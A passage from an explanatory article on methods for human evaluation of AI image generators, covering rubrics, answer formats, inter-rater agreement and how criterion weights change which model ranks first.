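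The three levels also suit some facets badly. If a prompt asks for three croissants and the image has three, it is hard to see what would make the count exceptional. Li and colleagues convert a 1 into 60 points and a 2 into 100, so a model that always counted correctly could score only 60. GPT Image 2 scored 59.68 for quantity on English prompts. That may mean it hardly ever miscounted, although a mixture of failures and 2s could produce the same figure. Li and colleagues list quantity among the abilities still developing. All the models also scored close to 60 for fairness and safety, perhaps because an image can hardly be exceptionally fair or safe.

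Li and colleagues also had senior experts give each image a broad score from 1 to 10 in each of the five areas. The experts' overall ranking of 18 models correlated with the facet-based ranking at 0.92 on Chinese prompts and 0.90 on English ones, so using the 56 questions instead of broad scores changed the ranking of these models fairly little.

Separate scores are less certain to reveal a model's specific strengths and weaknesses. For 17 of the 18 models, the experts' five scores lie within 0.7 points of each other, although the models' overall scores range from 2.40 to 9.10. Models that do well on one criterion may do well on all of them, or the experts may have formed a general impression of each image and let it influence all five scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. Narrow questions should reduce the halo effect.

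But the narrow questions aren't clearly more accurate. On the facet scores, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 beats the newer Seedream 5.0 for quality by 54.4 to 52.6, and Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model gained creativity but lost basic quality. The experts rated the newer model higher for quality, at 6.55 against 5.56. The facets may include faults that the experts overlooked, or they may omit something that the experts cared about. The model judge may also have made mistakes.

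### Rubrics written with communities

Raters need to know what a braille notetaker looks like to judge whether a picture of one is right, and training in art is little help. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) went to 27 people who know the objects: ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. "Artifacts" in the title means culturally important objects, not generation faults.

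In hour-long online workshops, the participants looked at generated images and photographs of objects from their own culture and explained which were fit to show to the public. The researchers turned these explanations into yes/no criteria, and an image had to meet all those for its object. The rubric for a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, has seven criteria. Several reflect how the cane is used, such as a straight handle and a tip at the bottom. Others rule out wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes, because participants did not want people to confuse the cane with objects that sighted people use.

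The researchers left out points on which participants disagreed, such as whether red reflective tape was acceptable. When they labelled the workshop images, they counted a criterion as met if the relevant part lay outside the frame, so a cane with its tip cropped off could pass. OpenAI's flyer rubric instead defaults to a lower score when there is doubt, and the same image could fail under that rule.

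Johnson and colleagues then tested whether someone other than a rubric's designer could use it. For each object, the researcher who had run the workshops and designed the rubric labelled 50 new images from five generators. A co-author who had not worked with the participants labelled the same images.

| Object | Images the designer passed | Same verdict from the second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% |
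| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% |

As with the hateful images, most of these raw figures overstate agreement because nearly all the verdicts were the same. A rater who failed all 50 notetakers without looking would have matched the designer on 92% of them. The guide cane is the most informative case because its verdicts were more mixed. The raters agreed on 64% of the canes, which gives a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of between 0.12 and 0.35, depending on how many canes the second rater passed. The designers did not label the images twice, so there is no baseline for measuring whether agreement fell when an outsider took over.

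When the two raters of each object compared notes, they traced many of their disagreements to the wording of the criteria. One criterion for canes was that the body must have "sections that are a white color". The designer meant that one white section was enough and passed all 50 canes on this point, but the second rater looked for at least two and failed six. Changing the wording to "at least one section" would remove the ambiguity, but those six images can account for at most a third of the 18 on which the verdicts differed. Another cause was the ban on decorative stripes, which left each rater to decide how much pattern was too decorative.

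The saree rubric ruled out "heavy embellishment", but the two raters agreed on that criterion for only 58% of the images. The second rater allowed no embellishment, while the designer remembered from the workshops that participants liked a decorated gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. Example images would probably convey this distinction better than a longer definition. The raters' final verdicts still matched for 94% of the sarees, presumably because most of them failed on another criterion anyway. Reporting agreement only on the verdict can therefore hide a badly worded criterion.

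### Criteria written by language models

Running workshops for every object would be slow, so some teams have a language model write the criteria. In *RubricRL*, OpenAI's o4-mini model proposes criteria for each prompt over several rounds, then picks the ten most important. It marks each image yes or no on all ten, and the share of yeses is the score that the image generator is trained to increase.

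The paper calls each of these criteria a "rubric". Ten people checked 1,000 of them, ten for each of 100 prompts. They judged 98.1% consistent with the prompt and found an invented constraint in 0.95%. They also agreed with o4-mini's marks in 94.8% of cases.

These are good results, but the check covers only the criteria the model wrote. If none of the ten criteria for the bakery poster mentioned the number of croissants, all ten could still be consistent with the prompt, and output A would lose nothing for the fourth croissant.

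A criterion can also fit the prompt but be factually wrong. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for each of their six objects from its name alone. GPT-4o required a screen on the braille notetaker, while the rubric based on the workshops rules screens out. It also required a red band on the cane, although the researchers had learned that red tape often signals that the user is deafblind. For the drum, it left out the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone. Its saree rubric was mostly right. A rater who knew only the prompt would have had little reason to object to any of these rubrics. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing model-written rubrics to community members as a first check, and working with them more closely if the rubrics are very inaccurate.

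### Compliance or preference?

One objection to detailed rubrics is that they measure compliance rather than preference. A rater using a checklist may approve a poster because it shows the right number of croissants, even if nobody would hang it up. Some rubrics are explicitly designed to measure compliance. Under OpenAI's rubric for logo edits, the judge must disregard visual appeal and treat near-misses as failures. Yes/no checklists also produce a tie when two images meet every criterion, even if everyone would choose the same one.

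*RubricRL* has the most direct evidence that checklist scores can track human preference, at least better than some other scores. Its developers trained generators on several scores and asked people to pick the best image for each of 100 prompts. People most often picked images from the generator trained on checklist scores. In a second study, people chose between two images from the same generator, and the checklist score matched their choices more often than two rival scores did. But the checklists could include aesthetics as well as the details of the prompt, so these results do not show that scoring compliance alone would have done as well.

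The community rubrics also did fairly well, with verdicts that matched the majority of participants on more than 80% of the workshop images. The researchers had written the rubrics from comments on those same images, so this result is weaker support than a match on new images would be. Participants also disagreed with one another about a third of the images, and no single set of criteria could reflect that disagreement.

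Without a rubric, raters apply their own unknown mix of criteria, so their votes don't measure pure preference either. Instructions can also turn a preference vote into a check of how well the output follows the request. Xu and colleagues told the raters in the MOSS-Image vote to put faithfulness to the request first. For virtual try-on, where a model puts a chosen garment on a photograph of a person, OpenAI's suggested "preference" question is which output is more faithful to the product while keeping the person unchanged.

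Organisers who want both kinds of information can ask the open question and use the checklist. The open question should probably come first, so that the checklist doesn't influence what raters look for, and the two sets of answers should be reported separately. For the bakery poster, organisers might report that most people preferred A but only B had the right words on it.

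## Which form of answer gives the most consistent ratings?

Once raters know what to judge, the organisers have to decide how raters will answer. A rater who notices the misspelled word on the bakery poster might rate the poster 3, answer "no", mark the word itself or choose the other poster, and each of these answers leaves out different information.

| Format | What the rater does | What the answer leaves out |
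|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | Gives the poster a 3 out of 5 | Which fault cost the points, and whether another rater's 3 means the same thing |
| Yes/no question | Answers "Is the text correct?" with "no" | Whether one letter is wrong or all of them |
| Word-by-word marking | Marks SEVEN as wrong, FRESH and AT as right | How bad the misspelling is, and how the lettering looks |
| Brushing | Paints over the croissant that melts into the plate | How much the fault matters |
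| Reference images | Compares a generated landmark with photographs of the real one | Whatever the photographs don't show |
| Pairwise choice with ties | Picks A, B or "tie" | How large the difference is, and whether either poster is any good |
| Pairwise choice without ties | Picks A or B | The same, and also whether the rater saw any difference |

Teams can combine formats. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), raters clicked on every faulty spot in an image, with each click covering a small disc. They then marked the words of the prompt that the image did not match and gave four scores, each from 1 to 5.

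### Fitting the format to the fault

Eldesokey and colleagues tested whether different criteria need different formats. They hired six professional raters, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, and had each of them use every format. For each of three tasks, they generated about 90 images from 30 prompts using three models (FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo).

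| Task | Format | Alpha (95% interval) | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Likert | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) | 62.2% |
| Artifacts | Brushing | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) | 0% |
| Text rendering | Yes/no | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) | 28.75% |
| Text rendering | Likert | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 18.75% |
| Text rendering | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) | 3.9% |
| Landmarks, styles, named entities | Yes/no | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) | – |
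| Landmarks, styles, named entities | Yes/no with reference images | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) | – |
| Landmarks, styles, named entities | Graded, with reference images | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) | – |

The last column is the study's own statistic, the extreme disagreement rate. For each image i, Dᵢ is the highest score that any rater gave minus the lowest. The rate is the share of images on which this gap reaches a threshold τ:

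EDR = (1 / |V|) Σ 1(Dᵢ ≥ τ),

where V is the set of images with at least two ratings and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The team set τ at 40% of the scale, which means two points on a scale from 1 to 5.

One unusual vote is enough to make an image count as a case of extreme disagreement, as when five raters give it a 4 and the sixth gives it a 2. Larger panels are more likely to include such a vote, so rates from panels of different sizes are not comparable. On a yes/no question, any disagreement counts as extreme, so the 28.75% for text is the share of images on which the raters were not unanimous.

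#### Artifacts

In the brushing condition, raters painted over the regions they considered faulty, and the score was the painted share of the image. The 0% rate of "extreme" disagreement in the table is weak evidence of consistency, because two raters would have to differ by 40% of the whole image to count. In the study's later test of four models, the artifact scores imply that raters painted less than 1% of the average image, so a difference that large was very unlikely.

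The rise in alpha is better evidence, since the two intervals don't overlap. But the brushing task also asked a narrower question, which may explain some of the improvement. The Likert question covered both realism and the absence of artifacts, so a rater could reasonably give a low score to an artifact-free but plastic-looking face.

Two raters can also paint equal areas in different places. Eldesokey and colleagues checked this with heatmaps. Raters generally found the same obvious defects but disagreed on how far a defect spread and whether reflections and compression marks counted. The team had kept the instructions short to imitate ordinary crowd work, so a fuller guideline might have settled some of these cases. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks* (2023), which calls the task "highly subjective", told its workers to imagine a perfect repair tool and mark every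 region it could improve.

The biggest weakness of brushing is that the painted area shows how large a flaw is, not how serious. A missing pupil covers a tiny part of a portrait and ruins it, while a faint smear across the sky may cover a third of the picture and bother nobody. Brushing also works badly for missing parts. If a man has no left arm, the rater has no clear place to paint, and Eldesokey and colleagues list this among the problems they have not yet solved.

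A second question about each marked region would help. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), raters outline every artifact and name its type, and then three raters score each outline 0 for no artifact, 0.5 for an ambiguous one or 1 for a clear one. These scores measure whether the artifact is there, but organisers could collect severity ratings in the same way. The raters drew the outlines in turn, each seeing the earlier marks and adding what was missing. This should find more artifacts than one rater would, but it can't show how far independent raters agree.

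#### Text

For text rendering, raters saw a tile for each word that the prompt had specified and marked it right or wrong. They could also mark the gaps between the tiles, to report extra text. The score was

max(0, correct words − gaps with extra text) / total words.

The poster that reads FRESH AT SEVAN gets 2/3. If the model had also added a stray BREAD at the end, the poster would get 1/3.

Yes/no ratings were the least consistent here, probably because raters differed on whether a small slip made the whole text wrong. Word-by-word marking avoids that decision, and agreement on the individual tiles reached an alpha of 0.96. The interval for word-by-word scores lies entirely above the one for yes/no but overlaps with the one for Likert. A team that only needs an overall score for text might therefore do nearly as well with the simpler Likert scale, though it wouldn't show developers which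 words failed.

#### Things a rater may not recognise

The raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time when asked whether an image showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named character. After the team had software retrieve three reference pictures and display them beside the generated image, that rate fell to 2.5%.

This is the study's most useful result, and it doesn't depend on alpha. The rise in alpha from 0.47 to 0.57 is much less certain, because the intervals overlap almost completely. The two figures also measure somewhat different things, since only raters who thought they recognised the subject answered yes or no without the references, while nearly everyone did with them. Even an unchanged alpha would have been a good result with so many doubtful cases added.

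Raters said yes-or-no answers were too rigid for judging resemblance, and graded answers brought alpha to 0.64. If the software retrieves a reference for the wrong building, however, all six raters may agree on the wrong answer. Raters without an art background still found styles hard to judge, because they didn't know whether to compare the brushwork, the colours or the composition.

#### How far the results carry

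The six raters in the study by Eldesokey and colleagues had degrees in computer vision, so they knew what a generation fault looks like. Crowd raters might paint faults less consistently, and designers might notice different things. The researchers conclude that four or five raters are enough, because alpha levelled off at about that many when they drew random subsets of the panel. But any two groups of four drawn from the same six people share at least two members, so the subsets were bound to be similar, and a new panel would be a better test.

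The team also increased the number of prompts per task from 20 to 30 because the statistics had not stabilised. This separated the intervals for brushing and Likert, and those for word-by-word marking and yes/no, but the other intervals overlap, although the team reports a clear separation between the competing formats. Adding data until the results look clear also tends to make differences seem firmer than they are.

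The study did not compare forms of answer for two very common kinds of question. It used only yes/no answers for plain facts, such as whether there are three apples, and only Likert scales for aesthetics.

### Four ways to judge prompt alignment

A much larger study, *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compared four answer formats for factual questions about whether an image matches its prompt. Its benchmark, Gecko, has about 2,000 prompts, half from existing datasets and half written to cover specific skills such as counting and colour. Forty crowd raters judged images from four models (Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5), giving about 108,000 answers in 2,675 hours.

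In the Likert format, raters scored how consistent the image was with the prompt. In the word-by-word format, they marked the words of the prompt that the image failed to match. In the yes/no format, they answered questions that a language model had written from the prompt. In the pairwise format, they chose which of two images matched the prompt better. Raters could answer "unsure" in all four.

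The table gives the average alpha over the models, or over the pairs of models for pairwise choice, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Format | Prompts from existing datasets | Prompts written by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.76 (0.66–0.82) | 0.69 (0.67–0.72) |
| Yes/no questions | 0.66 (0.57–0.72) | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |
| Likert | 0.64 (0.36–0.78) | 0.58 (0.56–0.59) |
| Pairwise choice | 0.45 (0.39–0.54) | 0.55 (0.49–0.60) |

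Wiles and colleagues conclude that the detailed formats are more reliable. Word-by-word marking takes only about 30 seconds more per image than Likert. But raters chose "unsure" much more often in the detailed formats. It made up 13% to 44% of word-by-word ratings and 30% to 37% of yes/no ratings, depending on the model and the prompts, compared with 2% to 20% for Likert. Part of the higher agreement may therefore come from raters declining to judge the difficult details.

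Detailed questions can also produce agreement on a wrong answer. For a prompt that ruled out cars, the language model asked whether there were cars in the image. Three of the four models scored 0.5 on that prompt in the yes/no format, though the same images got full marks in the other two single-image formats. Word-by-word marking is also ambiguous for some prompts. One of Gecko's difficult cases is "Some shirts and some pizzas. There are more shirts than pizzas." If the image shows more pizzas than shirts, a rater could reasonably mark "more", "shirts" or "pizzas".

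The answer format even affected which model came last. On the prompts from existing datasets, Imagen had the lowest average on the Likert scale and Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the yes/no questions. Wiles and colleagues recommend testing whether such differences are statistically significant before ranking the models, and many of the differences are not significant.

### What "reliable prompts" leave out

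Wiles and colleagues also tried keeping only the prompts on which raters tended to agree. They kept a prompt if, for every model and every single-image format, the disagreement on it was less than half the maximum they had observed. This left 531 prompts from the existing datasets and 725 skill prompts, out of roughly 1,000 each.

All four formats ranked the models in the same order on the surviving skill prompts. Agreement also rose slightly in the pairwise format, which the team had not used for the selection. It went from 0.45 to 0.47 on the existing prompts and from 0.55 to 0.62 on the skill prompts (averaging the paper's figures for the six pairs of models).

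Raters agreed most on prompts such as "a red motorcycle" and "five cats", and disagreed most on long scenes with several objects and prompts that asked for written text or named particular things. Among the existing prompts, those with very high agreement averaged 54 characters, and those with very high disagreement averaged 173. Leaving out the high-disagreement prompts would make a benchmark easier to score, but it would then include fewer of the requests on which good models still differ.

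Some prompts, such as "A futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal", should be removed because they have no definite answer; people imagine the future differently. Raters also disagreed about "a bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", probably because some of them had never seen the drink. That prompt could have stayed, since a photograph of the bottle beside the output would very likely have fixed the problem.

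### Is pairwise choice more consistent or less?

Pairwise choice came last in Gecko, yet many researchers believe people compare more consistently than they score. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) chose pairwise choice over Likert on the grounds that participants differ in how they use a numerical scale.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this belief with 150 Chinese paintings, 50 in each of three genres, and five experts per genre. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and overall quality. Two days later they compared pairs of the same paintings, choosing A, B or a tie.

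To compare the experts' scores with their direct choices, the team converted the scores into choices. If an expert had given one painting a 4 and another a 3, that counted as a vote for the first, and equal scores counted as a tie. Alpha was 0.373 for the direct choices and 0.309 for those derived from scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the pairs in their direct choices and on 28.7% in the derived ones.

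One likely reason is that the experts used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time and another did so 81% of the time, even though all had seen example paintings for each level and could look at them again while scoring. A five-point scale also forces many ties, because 50 paintings share five scores. The experts did the comparisons second, so already knowing the paintings may have helped a little.

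The results from Gecko and from the paintings are compatible. Zhao and colleagues compared the formats on the same pairs with the same three possible answers, whereas the alphas in Gecko were calculated on different items. Two images made from one prompt may match it equally well, which leaves raters no clear reason to prefer the same one. Zhao and colleagues chose good, medium and poor paintings, so many of their pairs were easier to judge.

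The choice of pairs can make agreement between raters very high. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight raters chose which of two images better fitted its own caption, and any two raters agreed 95% of the time on average. The paper attributes this partly to large differences in quality within many of the pairs. Agreement rates for pairwise choices are therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how close the pairs were in quality.

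Comparisons can also take far longer than scoring. The painting experts spent about 7 hours in total on scores and 108 hours on comparisons, or roughly half an hour per expert on scores and seven hours on comparisons. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons. The average scores of three experts correlated at 0.910 with those of their whole panel, and took about a fifth as long as one expert's comparisons. The 0.910 is inflated because the three experts make up most of the panel of five. When time is limited, having several raters give scores can still work better than having one rater compare everything.

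To compare two image generators on one prompt, a rater makes one choice or gives two scores, so choosing is probably no slower than scoring. But the 11 systems in the MOSS-Image vote make 55 possible pairs per prompt, while scoring each system once takes only 11 scores.

Zhao and colleagues combined comparisons with scores to address Otani's objection that comparisons give only relative results. They used the comparisons to rank the paintings, then placed the ranking on the five-point scale using a few paintings on which the experts' scores agreed closely (three to six for each quality and genre).

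### Should raters be allowed to call a tie?

Organisers who use pairwise choice have to decide what a rater can do when the two images seem equally good. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* left out a "no preference" button so that participants could not give up on a decision too early. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) included a "not sure" button because earlier work on image compression had found that this option reduced stress and fatigue.

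Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, ran the same comparisons first with a tie option and then without one. They were testing whether their system, which rewrites a user's prompt before an image generator receives it, led to better images than rival methods. Fifteen raters saw the original prompt and two unlabelled images, and judged aesthetics and prompt alignment separately. The team did this for 2,000 prompts and took the majority answer for each pair.

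The last three columns of the table give the new system's share of wins. "Ties halved" counts each tie as half a win, as in the MOSS-Image vote, and "ties dropped" ignores tied pairs. Both use the vote that allowed ties.

| Criterion and rival | Win / tie / loss | Ties halved | Forced choice | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, Promptist | 36 / 37 / 27 | 54.5% | 54.8% | 57.1% |
| Alignment, VisualPrompter | 39 / 32 / 29 | 55.0% | 55.7% | 57.4% |
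| Alignment, GPT-4o with examples | 42 / 23 / 35 | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| Aesthetics, Promptist | 54 / 22 / 24 | 65.0% | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Aesthetics, VisualPrompter | 48 / 18 / 34 | 57.0% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| Aesthetics, GPT-4o with examples | 53 / 17 / 30 | 61.5% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Forcing raters to choose gave almost the same result as allowing ties and splitting them evenly between the two sides. The largest difference was 0.7 percentage points, and the winner was the same in all six comparisons, so the forced votes revealed no hidden advantage for either side on these pairs.

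The reporting method changed how much a reader could learn. "36% wins, 37% ties, 27% losses" shows that for over a third of the prompts, the majority saw no difference in alignment between the new system and Promptist. "54.8% wins" could describe the same situation, or one in which raters nearly always had a clear preference but were split almost evenly. Dropping the ties makes the new system look stronger than either of the other reporting methods does.

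Ye and colleagues report kappa only for the vote with ties (0.40 for aesthetics and 0.43 for alignment), so their experiment shows how forced choice affects the result but not how it affects agreement between raters. In principle, forced choice could raise or lower agreement. If two images are equal, raters can agree on "tie", whereas forced votes will match only by chance. But allowing ties can also create disagreement, because raters differ in how readily they call one. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used the option more agreed less with the group.

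Some comparisons remain close even after ties are discarded. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection of votes on generated images, and removed every vote in which the rater saw no difference. Opinion was still almost evenly divided in 14.2% of the remaining comparisons.

On balance, the tie option seems worth keeping, because organisers can split ties later but can't recover them from forced votes. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell" would also help. The "unsure" button in Gecko's pairwise format covered both, so a rater who found two bottles of Irn-Bru equally convincing would have given the same answer as one who didn't know what the bottle should look like.

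### Which format for which criterion?

For text rendering, word-by-word marking has the best support. For artifacts, raters should paint over the faulty regions and then say how serious each one is, because the painted area alone doesn't show whether a smeared sky is worse than a ruined face.

Yes/no questions and word-by-word marking both suit prompt alignment, provided that someone reviews any automatically written questions before raters see them. Questions about a named place, product or style need reference images and a graded answer. More generally, yes/no questions work for facts but not for matters of degree. For instance, the rule against "heavy embellishment" in Johnson and colleagues' saree rubric would probably have worked better as a graded scale.

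For aesthetics and overall preference, pairwise choice with ties is the best option. Organisers who need to know whether the winner is good enough to use can also have raters score a few images. The evidence is thinner than for text, since the closest test used experts and paintings made by people. An alpha of 0.373 is also low by the usual standards. Changing the format increased agreement about beauty somewhat, but most of the disagreement remained.

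## How do the weights given to criteria change which model wins?

Even if every rater agrees that output A looks better for the bakery poster and output B has the right words, the winner depends on how much each criterion counts. The organisers can leave the weighing to raters by asking which output they prefer overall. They can instead score the criteria separately and average the scores, either equally or with weights that suit a purpose, such as printing posters. They can also collect both kinds of answer and use regression to find the weights that best predict the overall choices.

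Except when raters do the weighing themselves, the organisers calculate a weighted score. If model m scores s_mk on criterion k, its total is

S_m = Σ w_k s_mk,

where w_k is the weight on criterion k and the weights normally add up to 1.

### A winner that changes at 37%

Eldesokey and colleagues scored four image models on 18 skills, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Alibaba's Wan-2.5 scored higher than Google's Nano-Banana on text rendering (0.980 to 0.930) but lower on aesthetics (0.850 to 0.879), so which of the two wins on these skills combined depends on the weight given to each.

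Suppose only these two skills matter, with a weight of w on text rendering and 1 − w on aesthetics. Wan-2.5 is ahead by 0.050 on text and behind by 0.029 on aesthetics, so the models tie when

0.050w = 0.029(1 − w), or w = 0.029 / 0.079 ≈ 0.37.

| Weight on text rendering | Nano-Banana | Wan-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.879 | 0.850 |
| 20% | 0.889 | 0.876 |
| 37% | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.915 |
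| 100% | 0.930 | 0.980 |

A team making posters would probably give text a weight above 37% and pick Wan-2.5, while a team making wallpaper would pick Nano-Banana. The 37% threshold is imprecise because the gaps between the two models in text and aesthetics are both small. If the true gap in aesthetics were 0.015, Wan-2.5 would win at text weights of 23% and above.

### Choosing weights for a purpose

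IMG.LY, a company that sells image-editing software, publishes a benchmark that scores 23 image models on eight criteria and weights the criteria differently for different jobs. With equal weights, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 comes first with 3.74 out of 5, and the newer GPT Image 2 comes 22nd with 3.04. GPT Image 2 matched brand colours best and rendered every required piece of text exactly, but it ranks low overall because it is expensive and takes a median of 110 seconds per image.

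For merchandise and stickers, IMG.LY puts 35% of the weight on transparency, since a sticker needs a clean cutout. That moves Recraft V3 from 20th place to third, because it is one of only three models that return a transparent background. Its weighted score is only 2.82, so third place doesn't mean it does the job well.

Software measured what it could directly and a vision model judged the rest, so these are not human ratings. The company calls its weights provisional, and it sells tools for fixing the faults it reports. Still, the size of the changes is a good reason to distrust any single ranking meant for all purposes.

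Because the weights can change which model wins, a developer who has already seen the scores can often choose weights that put its own model first and justify them with a plausible purpose. Organisers should therefore fix the weights, and write down their reasons, before anyone rates an image.

### Equal weights that aren't equal

Averaging all criteria equally still gives more weight to qualities that are covered by more criteria. Of the 18 skills, only visual artifacts and aesthetic quality directly measure how good the image looks, so together they get 11% of the total. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an automatic scoring system trained on human answers, uses 61 checklist items for images. Twenty-five concern fidelity, such as the realism of details and hands, and only one concerns prompt alignment, so counting the items equally would give prompt alignment less than 2%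 of the total.

A criterion also has little effect on the ranking, whatever its official weight, if all the models score about the same on it. The four models' artifact scores run from 0.995 to 0.998, but their scores for "language complexity" run from 0.176 to 1.000. Language complexity covers negation, as in "a street with no pedestrians", and prompts such as the word RED in blue ink. With equal weights, it can separate the models' overall scores by about 275 times as much as artifacts can.

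Including language complexity in the average changes which model comes first. Nano-Banana beats Wan-2.5 by 0.908 to 0.895 on the average of all 18 skills, although each model scores higher on eight skills and they tie on two. Without language complexity, Wan-2.5 leads by 0.904 to 0.903. The evaluation used only 43 prompts, so the overall winner may depend on how the two models handled a few difficult sentences.

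One remedy is to rescale every criterion so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Nano-Banana still wins, by about 0.83 to 0.80. But rescaling makes the gap between artifact scores of 0.995 and 0.998 count as much as the gap between 0.176 and 1.000 on another criterion, which is hard to justify if nobody would notice the difference in artifacts. I would usually keep real differences in spread and report them.

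How ratings are converted to a common scale also affects the result. Suppose the aesthetics scores came from a 1-to-5 scale, with 1 converted to 0 and 5 to 1. If the team had divided each rating by five instead, the same ratings would have produced a gap of 0.023 between Nano-Banana and Wan-2.5 rather than 0.029, and Wan-2.5 would have needed only 32% of the weight on text to win.

### Why a gate is a very large weight

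A pass/fail gate, such as OpenAI's rule that a screen with a misspelled button fails outright, puts a very large weight on one criterion. Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the other qualities together score between 0 and 1. In a weighted average, every passing image is guaranteed to beat every failing one only if the gate has more than half of the weight.

Gates can also magnify small differences between models. Suppose Wan-2.5 gets each word on a five-word poster right 98% of the time and Nano-Banana 93% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, Wan-2.5 will get all five words right on 90% of its posters (0.98⁵) and Nano-Banana on 70% (0.93⁵), which makes the gap on text about four times as large. If this pass rate replaced the word score in the earlier example, Wan-2.5 would win with just 12% of the weight on text.

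Real mistakes probably cluster on the same posters, which would make the magnification smaller. A printer may want the magnification, since a poster with only four of its five words correct is useless. But organisers who choose a gate should know that it can change the results as well as simplify the scoring.

### Fitting the weights to people's choices

Regression seems to avoid the arbitrariness by letting people's own choices set the weights. The VisionReward team trained a model to answer its checklist questions, then used 44,000 pairs of images for which people had already chosen a winner. It found the weights with logistic regression:

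P(i beats j) = σ(Σ w_k (x_ik − x_jk)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x_ik is 1 if the answer to question k is yes for image i and 0 if it is no. This is the Bradley–Terry model, except that an image's strength is a weighted sum of its checklist answers.

The method needs relatively few votes. On one test set, its accuracy rose from 77.6% with 200 training pairs to 81.3% with 4,000, and didn't improve further with 8,000.

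Some of the fitted weights came out negative, even though a yes was always supposed to be good and the answers correlated positively with people's preferences. This happened because many answers go together. For example, the checklist asks whether an image is clear and also whether it is very clear. Regression can give one such question too large a weight and the other a negative weight, and still predict the votes about as well. The team set the negative weights to zero and fitted the rest again. A fitted weight is therefore useful for prediction, but it doesn't directly measure how much people care about a criterion.

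Fitted weights also depend on the images and on what the organisers told the raters. If every image in the training pairs has perfect lettering, text rendering can't explain any of the choices, so it will get almost no weight. 20,000 of the pairs came from the dataset behind *ImageReward* (2023), whose raters first scored prompt alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), they then ranked the images overall in a way consistent with those scores. Weights fitted to their rankings therefore partly reflect the instructions they were given.

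#### An early attempt for video

*EvalCrafter* (2023), a benchmark for text-to-video models, used regression in a more limited way. Liu, Cun and colleagues grouped 17 automatic metrics into four aspects: visual quality, prompt alignment, motion and consistency over time. People rated videos from 1 to 5, and the researchers fitted a linear regression within each aspect to find the combination of metrics that best matched the ratings. The paper doesn't print the coefficients, but it compares the fitted scores with plain averages on held-out videos.

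| Aspect | Plain average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Prompt alignment | 0.319 | 0.323 |
| Consistency over time | 0.544 | 0.567 |
| Motion | −0.382 | 0.450 |

The figures are rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Fitting the weights barely helped except on motion, where the plain average treated more movement as better but people preferred videos with little of it, so the regression mostly corrected the sign. For consistency over time, a single metric that measures unexpected changes between frames reached 0.690, higher than the fitted combination. Liu and colleagues kept only the 1,024 "most objective and professional" of 8,647 human scores, so the weights were fitted to a heavily selected set of opinions.

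These regressions set weights only within each aspect, so they did not estimate how much people care about motion compared with prompt alignment. Runway's Gen-2, the leading model, stays first until prompt alignment gets about 82% of the weight, with the other three aspects sharing the rest equally. Its lead is therefore far less sensitive to the choice of weights than Nano-Banana's.

### What drives an overall vote?

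Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) studied the weights between criteria more directly in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, which appeared at the AAAI-26 conference. They had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 open models. For each pair, the same rater answered seven questions on a five-step scale from "image 1 significantly better" to "image 2 significantly better". One question covered the overall result, and the others covered aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition (the position and number of objects), style and object adherence (whether the requested objects were there).

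People's overall answers correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, especially aesthetics. When the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same pairs, their overall answers also correlated with aesthetics, but Claude's, unlike people's, correlated strongly with object adherence too. Both models are now old, so newer ones may judge differently.

Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may be relatively unimportant to people. I don't think the study can establish that, because it reports correlations, not estimated weights, and a correlation can be low when the images differ little on that criterion. If both images contain the requested tiger and flowers, object adherence can't explain why a rater prefers one of them, even if the rater would have rejected an image without a tiger. The correlation for aesthetics may be too high because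 the instructions defined that criterion only as "aesthetically better", which a rater could easily take to mean "the one I like more".

### Do raters apply the same weights every time?

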